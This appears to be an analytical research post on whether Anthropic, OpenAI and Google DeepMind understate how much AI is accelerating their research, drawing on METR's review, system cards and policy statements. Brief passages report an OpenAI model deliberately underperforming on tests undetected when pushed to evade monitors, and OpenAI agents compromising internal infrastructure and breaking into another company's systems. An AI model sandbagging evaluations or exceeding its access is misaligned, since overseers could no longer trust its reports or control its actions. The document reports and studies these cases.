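Part of the disagreement may come from the two sides having different quantities in mind. In Benzinga's account, the public statement compares the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, which measures AI's effect. The RSP compares how fast capabilities are improving with how fast they improved in the past. If hiring or better management had also sped up the company's work, the comparison with the past would give the larger number. Anthropic could then have been right that AI had not doubled the pace of its research,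 even if capabilities were improving twice as fast as before.

This episode is the best evidence so far for selective understatement. The hypothesis predicts that a company that talks freely about its code will still be cautious about a figure close to a threshold, and Anthropic's public wording put the figure below 2 while its private wording left open whether it was. But the hypothesis also predicts that such caution would fade after February, when crossing the threshold had milder consequences, and the August report came six months later. Anthropic also gave its private report to METR, an outside evaluator that had begun its investigation on 12 August, two days before the August report came out. A company set on hiding its acceleration would have been reckless to publish a statement and then give an evaluator a private report that undercut it.

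### From the system cards to the share sale

Within a month, Anthropic's public tone had become much more urgent. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Chan and Huamani, he also said that recursive self-improvement had been the main driver of recent advances in AI.

Amodei's September claim is bolder than the one in the August report, though it gives no number to compare with the threshold. If companies understate selectively, they should make bolder claims in their marketing than in their risk reports, but a call to slow down is odd marketing and an odd way to avoid political attention. A reader who believed Amodei in September would hardly have been shocked to hear two months later that AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's work.

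Later that month, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. He also cites a figure of about 1.7 from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, its smaller and cheaper line.

"At least 1.5" is compatible with a true value of 1.6, 1.97 or 3. Publishing the low end of a range is one way a company could understate its speedup without lying. A careful technical team would also do this if its evidence ruled out small values but couldn't establish the exact one. The August statement ruled out large speedups, and the system card is more informative in one respect because it rules out small ones. Someone who read both would have placed the figure between 1.5 and 2, with no hint that Anthropic considered a value above 2 plausible.

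In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the RSP threshold of twofold acceleration. Telling investors and regulators this is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping the figure safely below 2 in every public document.

The timing of the S-1 statement makes it weaker evidence of candour. METR had finished its work on 29 October and published on 5 November, and Cotra dates the statement to the same week. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it must have seen the findings before they appeared. If it had filed a prospectus that didn't mention the threshold, and an independent evaluator had reported a twofold acceleration a few days later, investors could have sued. By November Anthropic therefore had little choice but to disclose the possibility, though it may have intended to all along.

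### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its review of the August report alongside a separate, larger study of whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any increase was due to AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

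Anthropic also shared metrics from several stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores from Anthropic. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

One of the more useful items was the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually date a model by its public release, but a company may use a model for months before releasing it, and may never release some models. If a company starts holding models back for longer, its progress will look slower from outside even if its research hasn't slowed.

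METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations who saw it were very unsure what to make of it.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could make it lose access to companies in future. These ties give METR reasons to be lenient towards Anthropic, so its finding that the August report understated the acceleration is more credible.

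They are less reassuring about the opposite bias, because an organisation that exists to warn about dangerous AI might be too ready to find acceleration. But Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and was surprised, which surprised him.

### How much faster Anthropic's models were improving

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rate of improvement, in points per year, is the slope of a line fitted to the scores of successive models. The observed acceleration is the recent rate divided by the earlier one.

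| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same ratio under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same ratio with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026, on well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no great surprise |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. The interval around this estimate is wide but still understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of which models to include in the fit. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

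Difficulty matters so much because benchmark scores don't come in natural units. If one model solves 60% of a set of tasks and the next solves 80%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra 20% were. The same scores could represent modest progress if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the earlier ones, or a large acceleration if they are much harder.

When a trend line is fitted through only a few models, a single jump can also look like a faster trend. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of gains at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the trend. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a one-off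 and that the underlying pace had not changed.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are added. The difference helps explain why Epoch AI, which tests publicly available models, had seen no recent speedup. An outsider who relied on released models would have underestimated Anthropic's pace, regardless of what the company said.

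METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes models from all developers, is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its progress before October 2025 look too slow and the later increase too large. In that case, the true acceleration is probably closer to 1.4. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor basis for judging Anthropic's models, and 1.9 would be the better estimate.

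Understating a company's past capabilities makes its acceleration look too high, so a company that wanted to keep its measured acceleration below 2 would benefit from making its earlier models look as strong as possible.

Most of METR's team concluded from the full evidence, not the AECI alone, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. It may not hold for "messy" work such as choosing a research direction. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's further caveat that Anthropic may have overfitted its models to the benchmarks, which would also inflate the result.

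### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The estimate was subjective, with substantial uncertainty, and METR said it had no decisive evidence. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main cause.

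With training compute ruled out, other possible explanations remain. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Computing power for experiments is another possibility, as Tadepalli argued. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Some of the interviews suggest how AI could be responsible. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days. The researcher said that with AI, they now tried far more ideas. This kind of labour uplift would speed up progress if some of the extra ideas were good and the company had enough computing power to test them.

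The staff's informal estimate of a twelvefold uplift is less useful. It came from emoji polls on Slack, and METR gave it little weight because respondents had not thought very hard about their answers.

Most of this help still involves people directing the work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life" that this might change soon. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress.

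The 80% figure affects whether "a factor of 2" was the right description. If capabilities are improving twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Using the AECI ratio of 1.9 instead gives about 1.7. Both are below 2, so even in October Anthropic could have said that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, and that would have been consistent with METR's central estimates. METR's range is wide, though, and puts AI's own factor anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6.

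### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the RSP and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The second condition is easy to accept, because AI doesn't have to account for all of the acceleration, and an 80% share is surely enough to make it a plausible cause.

The first condition is closer. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the RSP calls for the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR warned that this earlier period may have been a slow one for Anthropic. If the company had a faster stretch long enough to count as sustained, and that baseline was 10% higher, METR's central estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.8. The RSP also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only tasks that are easy to specify and grade. Someone at Anthropic could honestly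 cite either point as a reason to say the condition has not yet been met.

Cotra's case is stronger than these objections suggest, because the policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed. A company that expects to double its earlier pace meets the first condition before the doubling appears in its data. "May imminently meet" is only slightly weaker than an expectation. If Anthropic thought in November that it would probably reach a factor of 2 within months, it would be hard to explain why it had not already met the threshold. Anthropic could answer that it considered the doubling possible but not likely.

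Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, later replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

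McCandlish's reply does not explain why the public August report left out the possibility that the speedup at Anthropic had passed a factor of 2. If it was hard in November to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, it was presumably no easier in August, when the public report put the speedup below 2 and the private one did not rule out a higher figure.

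## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report about research acceleration

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has published plenty of data on how its researchers use AI, but no figure for how much its progress has sped up. Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds the Gemini models, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. In late November, its chief called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

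### Where the two companies put their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines two capability levels for each area, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI introduced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and still linked to it in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

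Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also has two levels for AI research.

| Company | Level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
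| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same total cost |

OpenAI's High level roughly describes a labour uplift. Giving every researcher a full-time engineer would roughly double the staff, which suggests an uplift of about 2, or less if researchers spend much of their day supervising the assistant. Under the central assumptions used earlier, an uplift of 2 speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The second route to Critical requires an observed fivefold acceleration.

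A company whose progress had doubled would therefore probably be past High but still far from Critical. OpenAI does not have to decide whether its progress has doubled, the judgement that caused trouble for Anthropic in August. Google DeepMind more or less has to, because its acceleration level gives a doubling as the example. Google DeepMind's baseline, the rates of 2020–2024, is also easier to exceed than Anthropic's fastest sustained rate.

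### How OpenAI has rated its models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) gave the same rating to GPT-6 Astra, a considerably stronger model.

The Astra rating rests on five tests of research skill. In one, the model has to find the causes of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In the other four, the model has to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, train a small language model more quickly, improve an open-source model within five hours, and solve 72 problems like those in machine learning competitions. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family, at speeding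 up the small training run, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra could design and operate a full-scale training run.

OpenAI had adopted this set of tests only in July, because models were close to the maximum score on one older test and another turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Companies normally replace tests that are no longer useful. Doing so also lets a company choose a new threshold just as its models reach the old one, so the change is at most a weak reason for suspicion.

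A more serious problem is that the five tests don't measure how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, which is what the High level describes. A model might fail a fifth of the debugging tasks and still save every researcher half a day's work. It might also pass nearly all of them and save little time, if people had to check each answer. OpenAI treats the scores as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs could bring out more ability.

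The model could also lower its own scores. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. If a model did that on the research tests, the company would unknowingly understate its capability.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks after the Astra card. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as below High. EconoTimes reported the rating the next day in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, "Kudos to OpenAI for admitting this rather than dodging."

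The praise is fair. OpenAI writes the tests, sets the passing scores and makes the final judgement, so it could probably have found a reason to rate GPT-6.2 Astra just below High. A company that understates its figures to avoid thresholds would have been tempted to do so. OpenAI's declaration that the model is High is therefore evidence against selective understatement at the company, and statements about AI-written code could not provide evidence of this kind.

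The strength of this evidence depends on how much of a burden the declaration placed on OpenAI, and by November that burden was probably small. OpenAI had already rated the original GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. It was encrypting copies of the model, monitoring everything the model did with tools, and testing its alignment before letting staff use it. A rating of High for self-improvement mainly requires stronger security, which OpenAI largely had in place. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI took some further steps on monitoring and alignment, but he doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

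OpenAI also described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it was deploying *externally* that met the High level, which leaves open whether an internal model had met it earlier. The framework's main duties at High begin with release, so OpenAI could have followed its rules and still not told the public until weeks or months after a model first reached High.

### What a Critical rating cost OpenAI

The cybersecurity rating is a rare case of a company crossing its highest threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it moved work on the model into more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%.

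The restrictions held back OpenAI's best model for a time, but researchers quickly found other uses for the hardware. Computing power for other classes of model rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Together these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI accepted this delay to its flagship, then announced the Critical rating and released the model anyway with stronger safeguards. This suggests that the company does not always avoid reporting that a model has crossed a threshold. But the danger would have been hard to deny, because on 20 July OpenAI had shut down part of its training system after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. No comparable event forces a company to admit that its research has sped up.

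### Whether the research intern implies the High level

Three days after rating Astra below High, OpenAI declared that it had built an automated research intern. Both judgements seem to be about the same model. According to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review in a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling Astra the research intern on the day it launched.

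A system could qualify as OpenAI's intern without reaching the High level. The intern only has to carry out well-defined tasks under direction. The High level requires help comparable to a mid-career engineer's for every researcher, so a system that managed such work only occasionally would fall short. A model that met that standard could probably do an intern's work too.

Some of OpenAI's data nevertheless suggest that it was already near the High level in September. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, which in hours is more than one assistant per person. Researchers were also taking fewer technical problems to colleagues, the kind of problems a mid-career engineer would solve for them. Astra was restricted for much of August, so older models probably did much of this work. If so, the figures understate how much Astra could help.

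However, people still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed. A good mid-career engineer should need less attention than that. An hour of an agent's running time may also be worth much less than an hour of an engineer's. The September rating was a close judgment that OpenAI could have made honestly.

However, OpenAI did not explain why it had not reached the High level for self-improvement despite having a working research intern. Its September post on research acceleration does not mention that level. The self-improvement section of the Astra card relies on test scores and does not include the usage data that OpenAI published three days later, which are closer to what the definition of High describes. Readers would have had to compare the two documents and guess the reason.

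OpenAI also did not convert the usage data into a speedup estimate. The closest it came was saying that the findings fit many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That statement is consistent with a progress speedup of 1.1 or of 3. METR could check Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" against private evidence because the claim included a number. OpenAI has published no such number, so even if an outsider with full access to its records found that its research was moving very fast, they could not show that OpenAI had reported the wrong figure.

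The question will be harder to avoid as OpenAI approaches its next goal, a true automated researcher by March 2028. Such a system might be close to the superhuman research scientist that would count as Critical, and under its framework OpenAI has committed to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. A halt would set OpenAI back far more than anything the High level requires. If OpenAI has a motive to understate a self-improvement rating, that motive will be strongest near Critical, so its honesty about High in 2026 is limited evidence of how it would report Critical.

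### Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up

In April, Google announced that AI generated three-quarters of its new code. In October, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a company reporting both a high share of AI-written code and little research speedup.

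Google DeepMind's main evidence was an internal index of its models' capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. If the index is sound, the observed acceleration factor over the period it covers was about 1, meaning little or no speedup. That would put the company well short of an acceleration level that gives a doubling as its example, unless the steady rate was already much faster than the 2020–2024 rate.

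The company also found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This qualifies the code share by showing that AI can generate most of the code while people remain involved in nearly all of the work. It is much weaker evidence about speed, because a change counts as steered whether an engineer typed one sentence of instruction or spent all day correcting it. If AI had only taken over the other 12% of changes, and these had needed as much work as the rest, output per person would have risen by a factor of about 1.14 (1 ÷ 0.88). If it had also halved the human time on the remaining changes, the factor would be about 2.3. At Anthropic, people were still directing most of the work when METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled.

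One result, from Gemini 4 Argon, was above the steady trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The explanation is plausible, since both can produce a better model without any help from AI. But a company that wanted to understate AI's share of an acceleration would choose the same explanation, and an outsider cannot easily test it. METR had enough data on Anthropic's training compute to rule out compute as the cause of the faster progress there, but nobody outside Google appears to have made the same check for Argon.

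A single model above the trend is hard to interpret, as Mythos Preview was at Anthropic. Argon could be an exception of the kind Google DeepMind describes, or the start of a steeper trend. The company's next two or three models should show which it is.

### The Kavukcuoglu interview

On 29 November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He is in a good position to know, since Pichai wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would oversee both Gemini's development and the company's frontier AI research.

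Timing alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The two statements came only weeks apart, and gains that were recent in late November must have come largely from work already under way in October. Research could have accelerated suddenly in between, but then Kavukcuoglu would have been describing a change that had had little time to affect finished models.

The statements may be about different measures. According to the headline, AI has led to faster releases, while the October report was about how fast capabilities improve. Suppose a company used to release two models a year, each 6 points better than the last on some index, and now releases four, each 3 points better. It releases models twice as often, but their capabilities still improve by 12 points a year. AI could cause this by helping to test models and prepare them for release, without speeding up the underlying research.

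Or the October report may describe observed acceleration, while Kavukcuoglu had progress speedup in mind. Suppose a company's models have gained 10 points a year on the index for several years, but good ideas are getting harder to find, so without AI the pace would by now have dropped to 7. The company's observed acceleration is 1 (10/10), and its progress speedup is about 1.4 (10/7). An engineer who plotted the index would correctly report no acceleration, and an executive who knew how much the staff relied on AI would also be correct to call AI a major factor in the latest gains.

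"Recursive self-improvement" is a loose term. Kavukcuoglu seems to have used it to mean AI that helps to build its successors, rather than a loop that runs without people. Google met that definition once its engineers started using AI to write training code. His claim, read this way, is consistent with the 88% of changes that still needed a person.

The statements are hardest to reconcile on Argon. If Kavukcuoglu counted Argon among the recent gains, he credited AI with a major part in a result that the October report attributed to computing power and organisational investment. "Organisational investment" might include building internal AI tools, but a reader of the report would not have guessed that.

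Google DeepMind also has a commercial reason to talk up self-improvement. The Next Web reported in August that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had told a summit at the University of California, Berkeley, that recursive self-improvement was "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis". Sekhon admitted that today's revenues could not sustain the industry's capital spending. If investors are paying for the prospect of AI that improves itself, an executive has a reason to tell an interviewer that self-improvement has begun.

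The selective form of the understatement hypothesis predicts a cautious report and a bolder interview. The same pattern could also come from a company that measured carefully and then boasted a little, or from different meanings of "speed-up" without any boasting. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it describes a measured trend, while the interview gives an impression of causes. To hide a doubling, the company would have had to publish a false account of the index, which is much riskier than leaving out an awkward sentence about uncertainty, as Anthropic did in August.

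### What outsiders have checked

Neither company appears to have had an outside review of its research speed like the one METR spent eleven weeks on at Anthropic. OpenAI uses outside testers for other risks. The nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities, and the security company Irregular tested its cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 card includes misaligned behaviour found by the UK's AI Security Institute. But OpenAI's Astra card lists no outside tester for self-improvement.

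Outsiders could repeat some of that work, because OpenAI's tests on open-source models and competition problems draw largely on public material. But the debugging test uses bugs from OpenAI's private experiments, and the low-level coding test requires its own hardware. The debugging test is also the one on which OpenAI explicitly compared Astra's score with its bar for High, so the evidence outsiders would most want to check is among the hardest for them to reproduce.

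The best available check on Google DeepMind's internal index is to test the released Gemini models and see whether their scores rise as steadily. Epoch AI's public benchmarking had shown no recent speedup by August, which gives the October report some support. But it could still miss an acceleration in models that Google has not released, as it may have missed one at Anthropic.

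## Whether these companies act as if they fear regulation

A company has a political reason to understate its research speedup only if it expects a high figure to harm it. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the second half of 2026 asking for binding rules on AI, which doesn't look like fear of regulation. But OpenAI's president and some of its investors had put millions of dollars into an election campaign against state AI rules. A company can also want rules for the whole industry and still fear being the only one that has to slow down.

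### Restrictions the government has already imposed

By the summer of 2026, government restrictions had directly affected both companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models.

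The officials were reacting to what the models could do, and they might not respond the same way to a research speedup. But they acted quickly and with few published rules, so a company would have good reason to be careful with any alarming figure and to prefer a written law, which it could plan around.

### Anthropic's proposals and what they cost

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic thought pausing alone would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company was ahead.

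Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the offer, because it applied only if rivals accepted the same burden. Reporting on the post, The Decoder noted that critics had already accused the company of fear-based marketing over Mythos. That month Anthropic's chief executive also wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and chip export controls, which Anthropic had supported, were "not enough" (Amodei, 2026).

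Anthropic made a more demanding commitment in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, announced that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whether or not other companies did so, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Such evaluators could compare a published speedup with the company's private estimates, as METR did with the August risk report, so a company determined to hide its speedup would have reason to keep them out. The rest of Amodei's plan, common limits among companies in democracies and then an international agreement, depended on others.

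*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still regarded stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new model to improve the next one. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

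A simple calculation supports Häggström's complaint. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one. Researchers who must use the old model for 14 days do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one (14 ÷ 1.2), so the company loses about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled research speed, the company would lose seven days. With a 20% gain and a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose 10 to 15 days per model.

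Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei explained that the company mainly wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In a close race, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay or the call for regulation disastrous.

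Amodei's waiting period would not depend on a speedup figure, so Anthropic could not avoid it by understating one, though it might argue that a model had not advanced the frontier. Support for this law is therefore weak evidence that the company would report a high speedup honestly.

### OpenAI's change of position

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Google also objected. Anthropic pushed for weaker enforcement provisions and, after amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

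Two years later, OpenAI's public position was very different. In July 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. On 6 September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The post appeared under the company's own name, as Fortune noted, so it counts as OpenAI's position rather than one researcher's opinion.

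Of these proposals, mandatory tracking is the closest to one that a company understating its speedup would avoid. How much it would affect OpenAI would depend on what the law required companies to track. OpenAI already publishes how much its researchers use agents, so requiring it to report usage would change little. If it had to publish an estimate of its progress speedup and the method behind it, outsiders with access to its records could check the estimate. The post doesn't specify which measures companies should track, and OpenAI wants to balance transparency against protecting proprietary information.

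Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed a wider programme in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calling for mandatory national safety rules and for governments to decide together when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse.

The four bills would affect OpenAI differently. SB 813 would set up a way to approve independent assessors of AI risk, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. Both could eventually make it harder to publish a misleading safety figure. SB 1119 would require safeguards on companion chatbots that children use, and OpenAI might have to comply too. AB 1864 would mainly regulate companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment for producing them, so OpenAI had little to lose by supporting it. The legislature had already passed all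 four, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on the need to slow down, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted companies' safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors or governments could enforce. OpenAI published the essay on its site, but under his name, so it is weaker evidence of company policy than the tracking statement.

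### The proposal to limit superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. A company would need adequate safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI also signed the proposal.

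The signatories said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but the proposal will not constrain OpenAI until somebody sets a limit. If the first limit were above anything OpenAI planned to build in the next two years, the company could accept it without changing its plans. Altman also still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

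Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called loss, which would be about 2.1 in this example. Better models have lower values of both.

OpenAI published its own figures when Pachocki made the suggestion, and he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* for publishing them anyway. Unlike a promise to respect a future limit, the disclosure took effect immediately.

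Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining and does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without changing its official score.

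The two curves give outsiders some evidence about observed acceleration by showing whether loss has been falling faster, but they do not show how much of the change AI caused. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore become more open about their rate of progress without committing to a figure for AI's contribution.

### The employees' letter and Google's position

By Willison's account, 1,324 employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026. They wanted "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

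Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passes on a count of signatures from the first day, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares of staff who signed are rough. Mowshowitz treats the last staff number as Google DeepMind's, but the list of names in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, includes a security executive at Google Cloud. If he is right about the staff number, the share of DeepMind staff who signed is below 1.9%. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the letter is a poor measure of what ordinary employees think.

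Employees risked little by signing the letter, at least at Anthropic, where Amodei had signed too. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list chose to remain anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI did so cautiously, referring to a need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Google's position is harder to establish. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment, both signed the letter. Their signatures show that senior people there take the danger seriously, but do not commit Google to supporting a law. A month later, Sekhon told a summit that self-improvement was becoming central to the case for investing in AI. He could sincerely hold both views, and neither shows how Google would respond if it were required to report its research speedup.

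### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces their spending using Federal Election Commission records.

| Donor | Recipient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
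| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Leading the Future, which opposes state AI rules | $25 million, with a second gift of that size under discussion until October |
| Investors in OpenAI | Leading the Future | Much of its original funding |
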